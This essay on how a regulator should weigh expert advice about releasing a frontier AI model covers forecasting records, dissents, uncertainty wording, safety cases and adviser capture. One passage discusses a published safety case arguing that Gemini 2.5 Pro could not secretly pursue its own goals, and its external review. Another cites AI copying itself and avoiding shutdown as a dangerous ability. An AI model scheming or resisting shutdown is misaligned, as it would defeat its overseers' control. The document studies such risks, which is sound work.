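Some of the 2022 predictions can now be checked, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists had given 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had also given only a 2.3 percent chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did. But both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did.

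Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue. The institute also found almost no relationship between how well people predicted these events and how likely they thought extinction was. So if Cooke's test questions resembled these, an authority could not have used them to decide whether to believe the worried group or the skeptical one.

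Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In a survey that ended on May 11, 2026, experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

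Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public did worst. Experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. However, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters overestimated progress on one AI test, expecting a higher score than any model achieved in 2025.

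This is awkward for an authority because the best forecasts of what AI can do have come from people who profit from it. She can give their predictions about abilities some credit, but a good record there is only weak evidence that a company can judge the harm its products might do. Estimates that assume slow progress may be out of date within months, so she should ask her advisers which AI abilities each estimate assumes.

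AI systems can now also make forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing a group of models' estimates of catastrophic risks. A commissioner could consult dozens of models cheaply. But models trained on much the same text are likely to share many errors, so a hundred of them might be only as informative as a few independent advisers. Alexander also notes that researchers have yet to properly test the models' ability to make conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another.

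### Consensus statements and dissents

A panel can also deal with disagreement by publishing only what every member accepts. This works well when there is a lot of evidence and most experts agree, as with the causes of climate change. Readers get a clear answer, and a company can't pick out the one expert who supports it.

Consensus works poorly when experts disagree about the most important part of a question. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. This range excluded any further acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand the process well enough. The panel disclosed this, but an official in charge of a sea wall could easily have taken 59 centimeters as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that the panel's focus on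 consensus had emphasized expected outcomes and left policymakers with too little information about extreme ones.

A well-known case for separate opinions comes from the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, asked people at NASA how often a shuttle would fail. Managers said about once in 100,000 flights, while working engineers said about once in 100. Feynman threatened to take his name off the inquiry's report unless it included his own account, which the inquiry printed as an appendix. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

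One famous success doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. A published dissent can also make a lopsided disagreement look even. The tobacco industry exploited this for decades by promoting the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer. And a panel that expects dissents may stop arguing too early.

For frontier AI, the benefits of publishing experts' disagreements outweigh the drawbacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so a statement that every expert could sign would probably omit what the authority most needed to know. The commissioner's five advisers, for example, might all accept a consensus report that calls the risk "low but uncertain". She would then never learn that one of them thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance of a massacre.

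Surveys of opinion can't replace expert assessments of the model under review. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. This majority view is about policy, so the commissioner can't use it to judge how dangerous this model is.

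The commissioner can reduce the harm that dissents do by setting terms for them. Dissenters would have to identify the finding they reject, give their evidence and state what would change their minds. The majority would have to answer in the same report. An adviser who merely dislikes the conclusion would find these terms hard to meet. The commissioner could also apply Anderson's test of whether each side has answered the other.

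### Finding the fact that matters

Forecasters call a question a *crux* if its answer would change what one or both sides believe. The participants in the 2023 experiment spent much of their time looking for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the typical worried participant and the typical skeptic.

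The answers to most questions that would change one group's views would hardly change the other's. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the skeptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or real attempts by AI to gain power.

The commissioner's question is about one model and one year, so her chances are better. She starts with the microbiologist, who said 5 percent, and the specialist in measuring AI abilities, who said 0.2 percent. She asks both to break their estimates into the same three steps and to give the probability of each step if the earlier ones have happened.

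| Step | Microbiologist | AI specialist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone determined to cause mass deaths gets past the safeguards | 50% | 40% |
| The model's help lets that person make a working weapon | 50% | 2% |
| The attack kills more than 1,000 people | 20% | 25% |
| All three | 5% | 0.2% |

The experts nearly agree about the first and third steps. Their disagreement comes from the second step, where the microbiologist's figure is 25 times as high. The commissioner can stop asking them about attackers' motives and concentrate on how much the model helps in a laboratory.

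Before anyone sees the result of the new test with corrected instructions, the two advisers agree on what would count as strong help. For example, volunteers with the model might have to finish at least twice as many of the difficult steps as those without it. Each adviser then writes down how likely they think that result is, and what the overall risk would be if it occurs and if it doesn't.

| | Microbiologist | AI specialist |
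|---|---:|---:|
| Estimate now | 5% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the test shows strong help | 80% | 4% |
| Estimate if it does | 6% | 2.6% |
| Estimate if it does not | 1% | 0.1% |

The commissioner can check these numbers without knowing any biology, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one. For the microbiologist, 80 percent of 6 plus 20 percent of 1 is 5. An adviser whose numbers fail this check has made a mistake or has not thought seriously about being wrong.

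The two advisers' estimates now differ by 4.8 percentage points. The gap would shrink to 3.4 points if the test showed that the model helps a lot, and to 0.9 if it did not. Their remaining disagreement would no longer affect her decision, because both would put the risk above her 1 percent limit in the first case and neither would in the second.

The skeptics in the 2023 experiment made a similar point. One of them thought that a 1 percent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, since both were far too high. Advisers can disagree about a risk by a factor of 25 and still give an authority the same advice. So before ordering another test, she should check whether any possible result would change her decision.

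## What the advisers' report should contain

In the new test, sixty volunteers with basic laboratory training tried the difficult steps, this time with correct instructions. Those who had the model completed 46 percent of the steps, compared with 20 percent for those without it. This meets the standard for strong help that the microbiologist and the AI specialist had agreed on in advance. The advisers now have to explain the result to someone who can't check their work but must sign a decision based on it.

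The advisers should begin by restating the question they think they are answering, even though the commissioner wrote it. In one Italian city, the officials, the scientists and the residents each had a different question in mind, and the confusion may have led to deaths.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. A technician who measured radon gas was alarming people by predicting a large one. On March 31 the national emergency agency brought a commission of scientists to the city for a meeting that lasted about an hour. Police had recorded a phone call in which the agency's head, Guido Bertolaso, called the meeting a "media operation" to calm the public.

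The scientists mostly discussed whether small tremors can predict a large earthquake. Small tremors can't do this reliably. One scientist thought a major earthquake was unlikely soon but said nobody could rule it out. Residents wanted to know whether to sleep in their houses. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter suggested having a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

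Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the victims would normally have gone outside after a tremor but stayed in that night because they felt reassured. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, on the charge that they had assessed the risk superficially and reassured the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad nevertheless protested that the court had punished the seven for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both rulings in 2015.

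A series of small earthquakes can make a large one a hundred times more likely than usual and still leave the chance in a given week below 1 percent. Suppose the scientists had written that the chance of a destructive earthquake that week was 1 in 500, far above normal, and that many old buildings would not survive one. Families could then have weighed the danger against a cold night outside, though most might still have stayed indoors.

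Prosecution is a poor way to get honest estimates, because it gives advisers a reason to exaggerate every danger or to stop advising. A written estimate would have been better for everyone except an official who wanted to say there was no danger. The public could have compared the official's statement with the estimate, and the scientists could have shown what they had told him.

### Words and numbers

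"Unlikely" was vague in L'Aquila, but the UN climate panel defines it. In the panel's reports, "unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent, "very unlikely" below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1 percent. "Likely" means above 66 percent and "very likely" above 90 percent.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. The 223 volunteers, recruited from a university community in Illinois, read 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the panel's 2007 report. For each one, they gave their best estimate of the probability the panel had in mind, and the lowest and highest values it might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, while a second could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time.

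Only 3 percent of readers without the table, and 6 percent of those with it, gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 percent. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the panel's definition. This scoring is strict, since a reader with roughly the right idea could still fail. But readers' best estimates were also too close to 50 percent, and they often put the terms in the wrong order.

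Those volunteers came from one American campus, but a much larger study had similar results. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) used 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term raised the share of people who understood the terms as intended from 27 to 40 percent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, but most readers still misunderstood them.

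Words can also suggest things that a number doesn't. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in an experiment with 481 British residents. Both phrases suggested a probability of around 20 percent. But when a scientist called a temperature rise unlikely, 48 percent of readers thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent when the scientist said there was a small possibility of it. Almost everyone who read "unlikely" also thought of reasons why the event would not happen. In a later experiment, both "a small probability" and a plain range of 10 to 33 percent drew attention to the chance that the event would happen.

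Standard vocabularies are also too coarse for rare disasters. The commissioner's limit is 1 percent, and two of her advisers first gave estimates of 2 and 5 percent. Both are "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale, which sounds like a reason to approve the model even though both exceed her limit. Ho, Budescu and colleagues add in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) that official vocabularies differ greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), written for the climate panel, Budescu recommended that a numerical range accompany every probability term. The commissioner's advisers should do this too, and base their conclusions on the numbers.

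Some experts refuse to give numbers because they think a number would imply more precision than they have. Giving a wide range mostly solves this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster, argues that there is no alternative to rough expert probabilities when a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options. The advisers should also explain what their range means. "Between 0.4 and 6 percent" could describe how far five people disagree or how unsure one person is, and the authority should respond differently in each case.

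### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers may worry that readers will stop believing them if they admit they are unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five tests of this: four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a range or a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

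People who saw only the number gave it an average trust score of 4.5. The range lowered this to 4.3, a difference that could have been due to chance, while the vague sentence lowered it to 3.5. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report. A larger study with 10,519 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr and colleagues, 2023), found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

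*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure", but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in all but one of their studies that people were, if anything, more likely to follow a forecast that came with a range. An adviser can therefore confidently state a range such as "between 0.4 and 6 percent".

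False certainty can damage trust more if conflicting evidence appears later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*) showed 328 British adults a government announcement that was either certain or uncertain about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, and then gave them conflicting evidence. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government.

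The results are less favorable for published dissents. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed research on health advice and found that people often react badly to disagreement among experts, even when they accept a numerical margin of error. Most of these experiments tested members of the public reading about subjects on which they had nothing to decide. An official who must make a decision may be more annoyed by a range, or more grateful for it. Some loss of trust is appropriate, because a commissioner who learns from the report that the evidence for a safeguard is weak should trust that safeguard less.

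### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose the advisers calculate that a release has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a mass killing. That figure is correct only if their analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the real risk also includes what might happen if it isn't. Let *X* be the disaster, *A* a sound analysis and ¬*A* a flawed one. Then

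P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

The first term is the risk if the analysis is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second does the same for a flawed analysis. If the analysis has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent in that case, the total is

0.1% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%

The true risk is about six times the calculated one, and 84 percent of it comes from the possible flaw, which should affect how the advisers spend their time. If they refined the calculation and got 0.01 percent instead of 0.1, the total risk would still be about 0.5 percent. If they checked the analysis well enough to cut the chance of a flaw from 5 percent to 1, the total risk would fall to 0.2 percent.

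A 5 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on it. An analysis can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

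Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American accelerator had used about 30 steps to put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis wrongly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out and corrected the calculation. The corrected risk was still very low.

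Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the collider's safety analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number. The published analysis was better because it included backup arguments in case its first one failed. It first argued that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

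Ord and colleagues praised these layers but wanted more work done before the collider was switched on. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the whole argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had shown that it was. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that doesn't show whether the analysis was good enough, because even its critics thought a disaster improbable.

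The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the analysis is flawed. In the commissioner's case, the developer might put it at 1 percent and an opponent at 50 percent. A reasonable starting point is the risk the advisers would have estimated before doing the analysis, since a worthless analysis should not change their estimate. They should also show how the total risk changes if this number is higher or lower. If an adviser's estimate already allows for being wrong, the panel should not add that allowance again.

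A second analysis can reduce the allowance a lot. If two teams work independently and each has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent, and the total risk in the example falls to about 0.12 percent.

The adjustment matters much less for larger risks. With the same allowance, an adviser who puts the risk at 5 percent would raise the estimate only to 5.25 percent. Critics have also objected that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one. That reply doesn't extend to a model that helps people grow pathogens, because it could plausibly cause a disaster.

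### Safety cases and the Nimrod

In many dangerous industries, companies present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "Releasing this model to verified researchers adds less than a 1 percent yearly chance of a mass killing." The company then divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the developer can recognize real researchers and that nobody else can reach the biology features. Evidence, such as a test of the identity checks, supports each smaller claim. Engineers call a doubt that could undermine part of the argument a *defeater*.

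This format lets a non-expert see what each conclusion depends on. A serious weakness is that people who already believe a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is.

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after midair refueling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review*, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

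The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a story of incompetence, complacency and cynicism", according to extracts in London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became what he called a "tick-box" exercise. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed it without reading the manufacturer's reports. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for dangers instead of assembling proof that there are none.

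AI developers have begun to write safety cases, and one has had a thorough outside review. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They tried to show that the model was not safe to use, to counter the bias that ruined the Nimrod case.

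The reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to support a real decision or only as research. It did not define "severe harm", and the "internal deployment" it covered could mean a small team or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also relied on the assumption that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. But in July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software mistake cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, both without any stealth. These were accidents, so they don't show that a hostile AI system could do the same on purpose, but they do show that the assumption was too strong.

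The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had listed some doubts without estimating how large they were. The review is a little harsh if the case was only a research exercise. The reviewers credited DeepMind with being unusually open, and they could find these gaps only because it had published its reasoning.

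Based on this review, the advisers should identify the exact version of the model, who would use it and for what. Ziosi and colleagues add that the scope should include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The advisers should describe the strongest evidence against their conclusion and what nobody has tested. They should also say when their conclusion will expire, because a model's safety can depend on its lacking certain abilities, and developers keep working to improve some of these.

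An open doubt does not prove that an applicant's case will fail, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns in a worked example. The example includes a table that lists each doubt, the part of the argument it threatens and whether anyone has resolved it. Such a table lets the commissioner ask about the doubts that matter most.

The advisers should also state their confidence in the evidence separately from the probability. One more trial would hardly change an estimate of 1 percent based on thousands of trials, but new evidence could double a 1 percent estimate based on analogy or reduce it to almost nothing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies how confidence in the parts of an argument affects confidence in the whole, using a fragment of a safety case about hacking. The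 fragment has seven parts, all of which have to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment, a reader would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A reader who was 95 percent confident in each part would be only about 70 percent confident in the whole.

This calculation assumes that doubts about the parts are unrelated. An argument that reaches its conclusion in several independent ways, like the one for the Geneva collider, can be much stronger. But a long chain of steps may be weak as a whole even if each step looks convincing. Because the executives who make release decisions may have little technical background, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend using pictures to show confidence where possible. A simple diagram with the weakest step marked would help the commissioner more than a paragraph about methods.

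### Whether the advisers should recommend a decision

Some people think a report should end with a recommendation, because a commissioner may combine a page of probabilities badly, and the advisers who best understand the evidence also know which conditions would work. Banning open recommendations could also encourage the stealth advocacy that worried Pielke. An authority can still reject a recommendation, as the US Food and Drug Administration did when it approved aspartame against its board's advice.

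Others object that every recommendation includes a judgment about how much risk to accept, which is the authority's job. If the advisers recommend refusal and the commissioner approves the model, she will look reckless even if she accepts all their findings and only gives more weight to the patients than they do. Most officials would avoid this by following the recommendation, which would leave the decision to the experts. A recommendation can also distort the findings, because people who have chosen a conclusion tend to present the evidence that supports it. Southwood's working party on BSE went wrong partly because it considered which measures the ministry would accept.

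The objections are stronger, but they don't apply to a conditional recommendation. The advisers can write, "If your limit is 1 percent, the full release exceeds it and the restricted release does not." This gives the commissioner a clear answer and leaves the limit to her. If she had not set a limit, they could tell her which options would meet each of several possible limits. The advisers have to estimate the effect of each realistic condition on the release, because an authority who sees figures only for a full release will think she must either approve or refuse it. If she wants to know what her advisers would do in her place, she can ask them after writing down her own provisional view.

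### A model report for the invented case

Haddon-Cave advises keeping such documents short, which suits an authority who has to read every word. The advisers could put the following on one page and attach their evidence. After the test, the original five advisers each revised their estimate of the risk from a full release, to 0.4, 1.5, 2.6, 3 and 6 percent. They also estimated the risk if only verified researchers could use the biology features. The sixth adviser estimated the benefits.

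**Report to the commissioner on the developer's application**

*Question:* If the developer releases this model through its online service, how likely is the release to lead, within a year, to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people? How would conditions on the release change that risk?

| Option | Mean estimate (range among advisers) | Total, allowing for a flawed analysis | Patients helped in the first year (range) |
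|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release as requested | 2.7% (0.4–6%) | 3.1% | 20,000 (5,000–50,000) |
| Biology features for verified researchers only | 0.2% (0.05–0.4%) | 0.4% | 14,000 (3,500–35,000) |
| Refusal | None from this model | None from this model | None while the refusal lasts |

| Part | What the advisers write |
|---|---|
| Findings | Volunteers with the model completed 2.3 times as many difficult laboratory steps as those without it. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5. The developer left an earlier, abandoned test out of its application. That test pointed the same way, but its instructions contained an error. |
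| Confidence in the evidence | Moderate for the laboratory test, which we ran ourselves. Low for the step from laboratory success to a real attack, where we rely on judgment and a few historical cases. |
| Allowance for a flawed analysis | We put the chance of a serious flaw at 5%. The risk would then be about 10% for a full release and 5% for a restricted one. |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Against our estimate for a full release: the volunteers had a well-equipped laboratory, which most attackers would lack. Against our estimate for a restricted release: 2 of the 40 false identities we tried got past the developer's checks. |
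| Not tested | Help for trained biologists, use of stolen researcher accounts, and attacks on the safeguards lasting more than two weeks. |
| What would change our view | If the chance of a serious flaw were above about 17%, the restricted release would exceed 1%. A test in which few volunteers could get the necessary materials would lower both estimates. |
| Dissent | The researcher on past weapons programs rejects our estimate of how often laboratory help leads to a working weapon, because well-funded groups with trained staff have failed. A team of novices that made a harmless substitute from start to finish would change this adviser's mind. The other four reply that those groups had no assistant to find their mistakes. |
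| Conclusion | If the limit is 1%, a full release exceeds it and a restricted release does not. |
| Valid until | The developer changes the model or its safeguards, or six months from today, whichever comes first. |

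## How companies and governments capture advisers

The quality of a report like the one the commissioner has just received depends on who wrote it, because advisers who wanted to please the developer could have used the same headings and the same careful ranges. *Capture* means that advice favors the interests of people the adviser depends on, including those who pay, appoint or can dismiss the adviser. It can happen without bribes or lies, because an assessment contains many borderline judgments and a sincere adviser can lean the same way on most of them.

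Suppose developers' influence gradually turns the panel from the earlier example, which caught 80 percent of unsafe models, into one that flags 30 percent of unsafe models and 2 percent of safe ones. If 5 percent of models are still unsafe, the results out of 1,000 would be:

| | Original panel | Captured panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe models flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
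| Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | 30% | 44% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is unsafe | 1.2% | 3.6% |

An unflagged model is now three times as risky, but a report that raises no concerns looks the same from either panel. The captured panel might even look better to the commissioner, because its rare warnings are right more often and developers complain about it less. Counting warnings wouldn't help her much. If she received ten applications a year, the original panel would flag none in about 23 percent of years, and the captured panel would flag none in about 71 percent.

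Capture can come through payment, the hope of a future job, the need for an applicant's cooperation, the shared outlook of a small profession, or a politician's power to appoint and dismiss. Researchers have measured the effect of payment best.

### Experts who know who hired them

The clearest experiment is *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013). The researchers gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on the tests courts use to judge a sex offender's risk of reoffending. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing many offenders. When they returned weeks later, each met a real lawyer, who led half of them to believe they were working for the defense and the other half for the prosecution (UVA Health, *Bias in the courtroom*, 2013). All of them then scored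 the same four files.

The 108 experts tended to give higher risk scores if they thought the prosecution had hired them and lower ones if they thought the defense had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the side made no difference. The researchers had assigned the sides, so lawyers could not have caused the difference by picking sympathetic experts. Not everyone was biased, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective.

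In real trials, lawyers choose their experts. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* cites cases in which prosecution experts gave offenders an average of about 24 on a 40-point scale of psychopathic traits, while defense experts gave the same people about 18. Experts also choose their clients. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists which sides they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would refuse only the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody would refuse only the defense. So some experts had chosen a side that matched their opinions before anyone paid them, but most had not.

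Asking advisers whether they are biased is unlikely to help. Murrie's team sent the participants their scores afterward, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants still thought the problem lay with other people. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones.

Bias may also affect what an expert emphasizes without changing the conclusion. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge a child's allegation of abuse on behalf of the defense, the child's side or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation did not differ significantly, but those working for the defense gave more emphasis to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the child's side. Half the participants used a structured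 method that compares rival explanations in a table, which made no significant difference. The participants earned only a small voucher and would never meet the client again, so the study provides little evidence about how a long contract would affect an expert.

Two experts can agree on a number and still report it differently. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey in which defense evaluators favored reporting an offender's risk over five years, with its margin of error, while prosecution evaluators preferred the risk over ten years and comparisons with high-risk groups. Similarly, if one attack in 1,000 gets past an AI safeguard, an assessor can write that the safeguard blocks 99.9 percent of attacks, or that someone who tries 5,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Before the tests begin, the commissioner should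 decide how such figures will be reported.

### Financial ties on drug committees

Unlike expert witnesses, who work for one side, members of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory committees are supposed to be neutral. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants disclosed a financial tie to an affected company in 28 percent of their appearances. Members had to step aside in only 1 percent of their own appearances.

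At 76 of these meetings, the committee held a vote on a particular drug that the researchers could analyze. Excluding every member with a tie would usually have made the vote less favorable to the drug but never changed the outcome. Members with any tie were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug. Oddly, this came mostly from members with ties to competitors of the drug's maker. The study found no significant effect from ties to the maker itself, but it could test for one at only 11 meetings, so it could easily have missed it.

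The FDA objected that a member who owns shares in a competitor and votes for the drug is voting against her own interest. It paid for a second analysis, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added meetings up to early 2008 and two more of the agency's centers. The analysis found no evidence that financial interests lead members to vote in favor of those interests. The FDA had a stake in this result, but the researchers used Lurie's data and methods, so others could check their work. Lurie's team had suggested another explanation for the puzzle, that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of general sympathy for the industry.

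A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), helped settle the argument by separating different kinds of financial tie. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. The last column below shows what the results would mean if a member without ties had a 60 percent chance of voting for the company.

| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the company, relative to members without ties | Chance of voting for it |
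|---|---:|---:|
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 (may be due to chance) | 64% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board seat, only with the company | 4.97 | 88% |

These figures don't prove that a board seat changes anyone's mind, since a company may invite doctors who already like its drugs. Either way, an adviser with such ties is a poor choice for the commissioner. She should worry more about someone who consults only for the applicant than about someone who also consults for three of its competitors. This wouldn't apply to advice on a rule for the whole industry, because ties to several companies would all bias the adviser in the same direction.

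Advisers' financial ties to companies rarely change the result of a vote, but they can when the vote is close. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 committee meeting about three painkillers that can harm the heart. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes for keeping the drugs on the market, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

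Companies can also pay the people who speak for patients. In 32 of the statements in Lurie's study, patient groups acknowledged money from a company that the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has given less attention to such ties than to those of its scientists. The commissioner will hear from patients who want the new model released, and she should ask who funds their organizations.

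### Future jobs, access and a small profession

Advisers can disclose money they have received, but not a job they only hope for. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The hope of a better job can also make officials stricter, because toughness shows their skill. A 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found mostly this effect. Which effect is stronger may depend on what employers want. A law firm that defends companies gains from hiring a formidable opponent, but it's less clear that an AI company would want to hire an assessor who had delayed one of its models.

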